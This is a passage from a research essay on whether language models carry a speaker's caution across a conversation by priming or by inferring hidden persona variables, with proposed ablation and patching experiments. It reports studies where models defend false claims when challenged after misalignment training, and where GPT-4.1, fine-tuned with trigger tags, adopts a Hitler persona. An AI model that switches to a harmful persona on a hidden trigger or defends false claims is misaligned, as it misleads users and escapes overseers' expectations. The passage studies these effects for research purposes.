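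They corrupted the descriptions in the examples, which made the right answer less probable. They then replaced only the conceptual part of the activations with the same part from an uncorrupted run. This restored up to 91 per cent of the lost log-probability, far more than replacing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the conceptual subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts its probability to about a third if the logarithms are natural. In most layers, the conceptual part alone was enough to keep performance close to normal.

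Performance did not collapse when the researchers removed the subspace, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer. The concept in this task is also the object being described, and a model could use such concepts constantly without inferring what kind of person is speaking.

### Disabling copying heads and removing a concept

Researchers could intervene on copying and on a concept in the same conversations. For copying, they could follow *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), which scores every attention head by how strongly it copies, sets the output of the top 2 per cent in each layer to zero, and compares the damage with that from disabling the same number of random heads. For the concept, they could remove a caution direction from the activations and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

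Each intervention needs two tests. One measures whether the model repeats a phrase from earlier answers, and the other measures whether caution carries over between answers that share no words. If disabling the copying heads stops the repetition but leaves the caution, and removing the caution direction stops the caution but leaves the repetition, the two effects rely on different mechanisms. If disabling the heads stops both, the caution may depend on copying.

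Some heads may do both jobs. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. The two groups overlap little, but heads that score highly on one measure also tend to score fairly highly on the other. When disabling heads of one kind, the paper therefore leaves the strongest heads of the other kind active.

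Heads also interact, which is a further difficulty. Olsson and colleagues warn in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that in-context learning in full transformers is not just the sum of each head's contribution. A mechanism that normally uses two heads may still work reasonably well with one. Xu and colleagues found that attention heads help build the conceptual subspace, so disabling heads could erase the concept before later layers use it. Researchers should therefore measure the caution direction again after disabling the heads.

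Even a clean separation would show only that the model needs to represent caution, which priming from money to medicine also requires. Combining these interventions with the free-or-ordered design would reveal more. The direction should be weaker after ordered answers than after free ones if it represents how cautious the adviser is, but equally strong after both if it represents how cautious the text is. Where it is weaker, researchers could copy its value from a free conversation into an ordered one. On the inference account, the medical answer should then become more cautious, even though the order is still in the context window.

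### Why each account can imitate the other

Each account can include features that seem to belong to the other. Suppose a model infers the adviser's type but assumes that people change, so at every turn it keeps only 80 per cent of the evidence it has accumulated. An answer's effect on the log-odds then shrinks to 80 per cent, 64 per cent and so on. The toy priming formula produces the same pattern when each push shrinks to 80 per cent of its previous size after every reply. A model that infers imperfectly may also react to wording, because it has learned that certain phrases usually come from certain kinds of speaker.

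With enough added rules, the priming account can likewise make every prediction in the inference column of the table. A defender could say that an answer influences later answers less when the model was ordered to give it or when a different speaker gave it, and that repetitions add little.

Priming and inference may even be the same process described in different ways. If training has made each answer's push equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, then adding up the pushes is Bayesian inference, and the attention heads that pass them on would be how the network carries it out. In that case, no experiment could show that the model was primed instead of inferring.

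### What each account has to commit to

The accounts become testable when their defenders fix the details before seeing the results. A defender of priming has to say how to measure similarity, for example by the number of shared words or by the distance between two sentences in a model's activations. She should use one set of conversations to estimate how strong the priming effect is and how quickly it fades, then apply the same values to the next set. She must also state whether the effect depends on who gave the earlier answers and why. If she says it does not, it would count against her account if carry-over disappeared when someone else gave those answers, or when the model gave them because it was instructed to.

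A defender of the inference account has to name the possible concepts in advance and estimate the prior and likelihoods separately. In new sessions, researchers could measure how often the model gives each answer when told to be a cautious adviser and when told to be a bold one. Those frequencies give the likelihood ratios, and a test with no earlier answers helps set the prior. Researchers can then use Bayes' rule to predict the effect of any set of earlier answers without further adjustment. If the defender expects older evidence to count for less because speakers change, she should choose one rate of change and use it in every experiment.

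The concept-inference account also requires that one estimate govern several kinds of behaviour. Evidence that makes the adviser seem cautious should affect advice about surgery, travel and lending in proportions that can be calculated beforehand. If each subject needs its own estimate, the hidden concept explains no more than separate priming effects would.

Both sides could then predict results for new combinations, such as ten answers that another adviser was ordered to give, followed by one that this adviser gave freely. If their predictions still agree for every combination anyone can devise, the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the model, and behavioural experiments cannot resolve it.

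## What structure would the hidden variable need?

A defender of concept inference who names the possible concepts in advance also has to say how those concepts are related. Bigelow and colleagues' belief formula has one hidden variable with two values, the target persona and everything else. A structured latent-variable model has several linked variables, such as an adviser's caution, her tone and the task she thinks she is doing.

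### Why two concepts are too few

"Everything else" is a mixture of many personas, and their proportions change as evidence arrives. In the adviser example with a 2 per cent prior, advisers who were not very cautious chose the safe option 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a quarter of them are moderate and choose it half the time, and the rest are bold and choose it 10 per cent of the time. The average is still 20 per cent, so the first safe answer multiplies the odds of a very cautious adviser by 4. But it also makes a bold adviser less likely, so the remaining alternatives are mostly moderate. The second safe answer therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.3, the third by 1.75 and the fourth by 1.6.

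After three safe answers, the probability that the adviser is very cautious is 25 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when there were only two types of adviser. Yet the chance that the next answer is safe is about the same in both versions, at 57 and 54 per cent. We therefore can't infer from a model's behaviour at one point in a conversation how much probability it assigns to a particular persona.

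The extra type may also explain why later examples count for less, an effect that Bigelow and colleagues had to build into their formula as a discount. The alternatives that remain after the early evidence resemble the persona, so further evidence does less to distinguish them from it. In their one task without a persona, models learned swapped meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the new labelling is again one concept and everything else is the other.

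### Types and scales

The simplest extension is a longer list of types, which the mixture formula already allows because it adds up over all concepts. But caution may be a matter of degree. If θ is the adviser's chance of giving a safe answer, the sum becomes an integral over every value of θ from 0 to 1:

p(safe | x) = ∫ θ × p(θ | x) dθ

When all values of θ are equally likely at the start, the integral has a simple solution:

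p(safe | x) = (safe answers so far + 1) / (all answers so far + 2)

After three safe answers in three, the estimated probability that the next answer is safe is 4/5. This estimate comes from exact Bayesian inference about a hidden level of caution, but it depends only on a running count, which a priming mechanism could keep equally well.

*In-context learning before specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) works out when a network learns to count and when it learns a list of types. Its artificial documents each come from one of a fixed number of topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for the words in a small vocabulary. One ideal predictor stores all the topics and infers which one the document comes from. The other stores none and uses the formula above, with the vocabulary size in place of the 2.

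Small transformers trained on 32 topics behaved like the predictor with stored topics. Their predictions for documents on new topics were worse than giving every word the same probability. Transformers trained on 8,192 topics used something close to the counting rule for both old and new topics. According to the theory, a network switches from counting to using stored topics once it has trained on many more words than the number of topics multiplied by the vocabulary size.

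The same network can do both. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as the rolls of a biased die, where each die is a different task. They define a task vector as the average of the network's activations on one task minus the average over all tasks. Partway through a sequence, the activations were roughly

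overall average + the sum, over tasks k, of β_k × (task vector k) + a part for the current token

The weights β add up to 1, and they closely followed the correct Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. When the researchers set the weights to new values, the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture. For dice, the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

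For dice that were not in the training data, the networks used directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. Suppressing the task vectors removed all of the network's gain from context on the common dice, but only 12 per cent of the gain on new ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 4 per cent of the gain on common dice and 96 per cent on new ones. This is strong evidence for two mechanisms, at least in small networks. If assistants work in a similar way, the model might store a famous persona as a type but estimate a stranger's caution as a quantity from the conversation.

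Yan and colleagues also looked for this geometry in ordinary language models, using three of the personas from Bigelow and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one persona, followed by "Another statement about myself:", and described its activations as a weighted mix of three persona vectors. That persona's weight rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements grew.

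That looks like a belief settling on one type, but the three weights had to add up to 1, so the method could not detect whether the model expected some other speaker. An ordinary assistant surely does not start by giving each of these personas a probability of one third. The researchers built the vectors from other statements by the same personas, so the activations might have moved towards the right vector even if they only averaged the text so far. The researchers did not test whether changing the weights would change the model's next statement, and they say that such causal tests in pretrained models have yet to be done.

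### Separate variables for traits and style

An adviser can be cautious and friendly, cautious and curt, or bold and friendly. A single list of types needs an entry for every combination. The alternative is to keep one belief about the trait *t* and another about the style *s*:

p(y | x) = the sum, over all t and s, of p(y | t, s) × p(t | x) × p(s | x)

Five characteristics with three levels each have 243 combinations, so a full set of probabilities takes 242 numbers (the last follows because they add up to 1). Separate beliefs about the five characteristics take only 2 numbers each, or 10 in all.

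Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this case with small transformers in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Five hidden processes ran side by side, each with a three-dimensional state, and every token combined all five outputs with nothing to mark the separate parts. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, while a full table would have needed 135. When the researchers linked the processes so that keeping separate beliefs about them lost some information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and gradually added dimensions.

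Separate variables for name and values would explain how GPT-4.1 could introduce itself as Voldemort but refuse to act like him. They would also make one kind of inference harder. Suppose the model does not know whether the user instructed the adviser to give safe answers. A safe answer then makes it more likely both that the adviser is cautious and that the user gave the instruction. If the user later reveals that she did, the model should lower its estimate of the adviser's caution. Nothing links two separate beliefs in a way that would produce this correction, although a transformer could still make it by going back to the earlier text. An experimenter could test this by revealing the instruction only after the answers. A model that discounts instructed answers when it sees the instruction first, but not when it sees it last, might be inferring concepts with too simple a structure.

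### Variables tied to a speaker or a cue

A conversation has at least two speakers, and evidence about one should not automatically count as evidence about the other. The belief therefore needs a label for the speaker:

p(y | x, speaker i) = the sum, over all c, of p(y | c) × p(c | what speaker i has said, and to what)

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on the joint output of two artificial agents that responded to each other. The networks represented their beliefs about each agent in a separate part of their activations. The researchers replaced the part for one agent with the same part from another sequence, and calculated what the correct predictions would be if only that belief had changed. The swap moved the networks' predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones, although it did not work for every process they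 tried.

A cue in the text can play the same role as a speaker. Berczi and colleagues found that untagged facts about Hitler made models adopt his identity. They also mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and typical assistant answers in one context, with start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. The model then identified as Hitler nearly every time the next question had tags, but stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it had none. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the pattern, so the tags controlled which persona appeared.

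Priming can explain this much. A tagged question shares its tags with the tagged facts. This makes the question more similar to those facts, so the toy priming formula gives them more influence.

The next experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler persona only when the tags were present. The model then identified as Hitler in 60 per cent of its answers to tagged questions. Adding tagged assistant answers to the context reduced this to 0 per cent, while adding untagged ones raised it to 72 per cent. Under simple priming, untagged assistant answers might have little effect on a tagged question, but they should not make the Hitler persona more likely.

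Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs about tagged and untagged text. But if the beliefs were fully separate, untagged answers should have left the rate at 60 per cent. Explaining a rise requires another hidden variable, for whether the tags switch the persona in this conversation. The fine-tuning taught the model the rule that they do, and this rule predicts that untagged answers will come from the assistant. Suppose a tagged question brings out Hitler 90 per cent of the time if the rule applies and never otherwise. A rate of 60 per cent then means odds of 2 to 1 that the rule applies, and 72 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the untagged answers would only have to double the odds.

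The rise may also be partly chance. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in the researchers' other identity tests, a rise of 12 percentage points is only about 1.8 times its standard error. The fall from 60 per cent to zero is far too large to be explained by chance.

### Variables that change during a conversation

Models drift and can return quickly to their usual tone, which a fixed persona does not explain well. In a changing-variable model, the belief is updated in two steps, first for a possible change of persona and then for the new evidence:

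new belief in c ∝ p(latest answer | c) × the sum, over all earlier personas c′, of p(c | c′) × old belief in c′

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(c | c′) is the chance that a speaker with persona c′ has changed to c since the last answer.

In the adviser example with a fixed type, the probability that the adviser was very cautious fell below one half only when 18 risky answers had followed the 20 safe ones. If the adviser's type has a 5 per cent chance of changing in either direction before each answer, that probability never rises above about 98 per cent. One risky answer then reduces it to 78 per cent and a second to 43 per cent.

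Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, describe such changes as a path through a space of beliefs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures there and rescues them. The happiness rating fell and the sadness rating rose, then both reversed at the end.

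The researchers could predict these ratings from the model's activations while it read only the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The six emotions also behaved like positions in a space with fewer than six dimensions. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close in the activations (the distances correlated at 0.92). Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. The distances between emotions partly predicted how far such effects would spread.

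If traits work the same way, a change that makes an adviser more cautious may also make her more pessimistic, and the size of this side effect should depend on how close the two traits are. But finding a path through emotions does not yet show that there is one through personas, because the concepts in these stories describe the whole text rather than a particular character. The predictions from activations were also almost as accurate for a set of unrelated concepts, with a typical error of 0.11, so accurate predictions alone are not evidence of a neat underlying space.

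In the theory behind the study, each point on the path is a set of probabilities, but the measurement is an average rating. A 5 for sadness could mean that the model puts most of its probability on "moderately sad", or that it splits it between "not sad" and "very sad". These two states should respond very differently to the next sentence.

### A disposition that sets the starting point

To explain behaviour across sessions, the model needs a part that stays the same when the text is gone. For one model's behaviour in one turn, we can write

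behaviour = overall average + disposition + session effect + turn effect

The disposition comes from the weights and is the same in all of a model's sessions. The session effect is the same for every turn in one session, and the turn effect is new at each turn. Suppose these parts are independent and vary as follows.

| Part | Variance | Shared by two turns in the same session | Shared by two turns in different sessions of one model |
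|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Session effect | 3 | Yes | No |
| Turn effect | 1 | No | No |

The total variance is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The correlation between two turns is the variance they share divided by the total:

- In the same session, it is (1 + 3) / 5 = 0.8.
- In different sessions, it is 1 / 5 = 0.2.

The disposition is exactly the same in the new session, even though the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2. It is harder to detect because the session effect varies three times as much as the disposition does.

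To measure a disposition, researchers need many sessions more than long questionnaires, because asking more questions in each session would barely help. If a researcher averages ten turns from one session and compares the result with the average of ten turns from another, the variance of the turn effect shrinks to 0.1, but the correlation rises only to 1/4.1, or 0.24. If she instead averages one turn from each of ten sessions and compares the result with the average from ten other sessions, the variance of the session effect shrinks too, and the correlation rises to 1/1.4, or 0.71.

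The disposition can also be the starting point for inference. Berczi and colleagues express the log-odds of a persona as the sum of three terms: the prior from the original training, a shift from any fine-tuning and a shift from the context. The first two are present in every session, while the third builds up again from new text.

### Where the session effect could come from

Unlike a person, who may arrive at a conversation in a bad mood, a language model is in the same state in any two sessions that begin with the same text, until the software picks different tokens at random. The session effect must therefore come from differences in the text, which can arise from different users, different prompts or the model's own early answers.

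Priming alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose a model has no concept of an adviser and follows the counting rule, so the probability that its next answer is safe is (safe answers so far + 1) / (all answers so far + 2). Its first answer is safe with probability 1/2. If the first is safe, the second is safe with probability 2/3, and if both are safe, the third is safe with probability 3/4. The chance of three safe answers in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

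Suppose instead that each session has a hidden level of caution, with every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that earlier answers have no influence. The chance of three safe answers in a row is again 1/4. The two models give the same probability to every sequence of answers, so we could not tell them apart from any number of undisturbed sessions. In both models, the correlation between any two answers in a session is 1/3, however far apart the answers are.

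Fading priming would look different from a constant session effect, but not from one that changes slowly.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's own early text affects its later answers. They gave a model 30 cases in each of three subject areas and had it write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. After each piece, they asked it five times for a probability, such as the probability that a patient had kidney disease. About half of the variation in the answers for one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so random choices early in a session had created a session effect about as large as the turn effect. However, the reasoning contained arguments about the case, and a model could have followed them without being primed or inferring anything about a speaker.

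### Fitting a hidden variable to behaviour

The main part of the same study is the most careful attempt so far to fit a hidden variable and test it on behaviour left out of the fit. Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number, a model's degree of belief in a fact, could predict all the model's decisions that depend on that fact. They used nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each area. The areas included the kidney patients, games of Werewolf, where players have to work out who secretly belongs to the enemy side, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast.

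Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the fact was, and the other 13 asked for decisions. Some decisions had a stated threshold, such as screening the patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. Others implied the same threshold by making a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm or by offering a bet at 2 to 1. A model that puts the chance at 25 per cent should answer no to all three kinds of decision.

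The researchers linked the hidden belief *z* to each yes-or-no decision *j* with a simple formula:

log-odds of "yes" to prompt j = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z)

The number β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The α and β values were estimated on one set of cases. For new cases, *z* was estimated from one kind of answer and then used to predict the other kind.

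For the most capable models, the formula ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. It remained accurate for a framing of the decision, or a whole subject area, that the researchers had left out of the fit. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

The prompts were separate, so no answer could prime another. The consistency came from the weights and the description of the case, which was the same each time. That makes the study a good template for finding a stable variable, but the variable is a belief about a patient or a game, not about the speaker. It could also be simpler than a belief, because an impression of how sick a patient looks on paper could drive all 16 answers. The best evidence for more than an impression is that the strongest models'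 decisions changed at close to the right thresholds, however the researchers expressed those thresholds.

It is also unsurprising that one number was enough, because every prompt concerned the same yes-or-no fact. Describing advice about surgery, lending and travel might take several numbers. To use the method on personas, researchers would have to collect many different decisions within each session, estimate the adviser's caution from some of them and predict the rest.

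### Why behaviour does not reveal the structure

Statisticians call a structure identifiable if enough data would distinguish it from the alternatives. Many of the structures above are not identifiable from the usual experiments, because those experiments record only an earlier answer and a later one from each conversation.

In the earlier example, half the advisers are cautious and give safe answers 80 per cent of the time, and half are bold and give them 20 per cent of the time. Half of all answers are safe, and a safe answer follows a safe one 68 per cent of the time. We get the same two figures if 26.5 per cent of advisers always choose the safe option and the rest choose it 32 per cent of the time. The two versions differ only when we look at three or more answers. Three in a row are safe in 26 per cent of conversations in the first version and 29 per cent in the second, and it would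 take roughly a thousand conversations to detect the difference.

According to Cagnetta and Christensen, three words per artificial document are normally enough to identify the topics, though not their names, if there are no more topics than words in the vocabulary. More topics require longer documents. This assumes that the words are independent once the topic is known. Answers in a conversation do not meet that assumption if priming also plays a part, because later answers then depend directly on earlier ones.

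Some structures can fit any behaviour. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process producing two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. A model with two hidden advisers would therefore fit one adviser's answers about money and health, whether or not the network contains two advisers. Smolin and Wilder warn that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it is flexible enough. For example, its first digit could store the answer to the first prompt, its second digit the answer to the second, and so on. They insisted on a simple formula because such a variable would fit perfectly without explaining the behaviour.

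A variable that predicts behaviour is useful to an observer, but the network may not contain it. Models with different internal states can also behave the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues compared two kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B, one that taught the model historical characters and one that made it broadly misaligned. When challenged, the models defended false claims at similar rates (62 and 56 per cent), although the claims differed. But the character training had moved the relevant false statements only 12 per cent of the way from "false" to "true" in the model's activations, compared with 28 per cent for the most affected statements in the misaligned model. An observer who fitted a variable for "believes false things" to the models' answers would have missed this difference.

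In other cases the network may keep far more information than a simple variable contains. Yan and colleagues hid strings of matching brackets among random symbols. The number of brackets still open, one possible summary of a string, left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, while the full string up to that point left only about 3 per cent. A conversation whose next answer depends on scattered details may likewise have no short summary.

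### What a successful account would have to predict

Defenders of a structured account have to name the concepts in advance, specify the number of variables and which behaviours each one affects, and then predict results of a different kind.

The two-level example shows what such a prediction could look like. Someone who has estimated the variances as 1, 3 and 1 from pairs of turns must also predict a correlation of 0.24 between ten-turn averages from two sessions, and 0.71 between averages over ten sessions. She must also expect the first and second turns to correlate as strongly as the first and tenth.

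If the account ties a variable to speakers or cues, it has to specify in advance how far evidence from one carries over to another, and in which direction. In the tagged experiment, if beliefs are fully separate, untagged assistant answers should have no effect on answers to tagged questions. Under simple priming, they should make Hitler no more likely, and under a hidden rule about the tags, they should make him more likely. A repeat with a few hundred answers per condition could show which prediction is right, as long as nobody chooses between the three after seeing the result.

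The hidden-variable account should also predict new conversations better than a counting rule with the same number of adjustable parameters. Testing this requires sessions containing answers that the model was instructed to give or that someone else wrote, because the account and the rule can make identical predictions in undisturbed sessions.

Finally, if the network itself uses these variables, researchers should be able to find each one in the activations and change it without changing the others. Raising the variable for caution should change the advice on every subject it governs, but not the adviser's tone or the model's estimate of other speakers.
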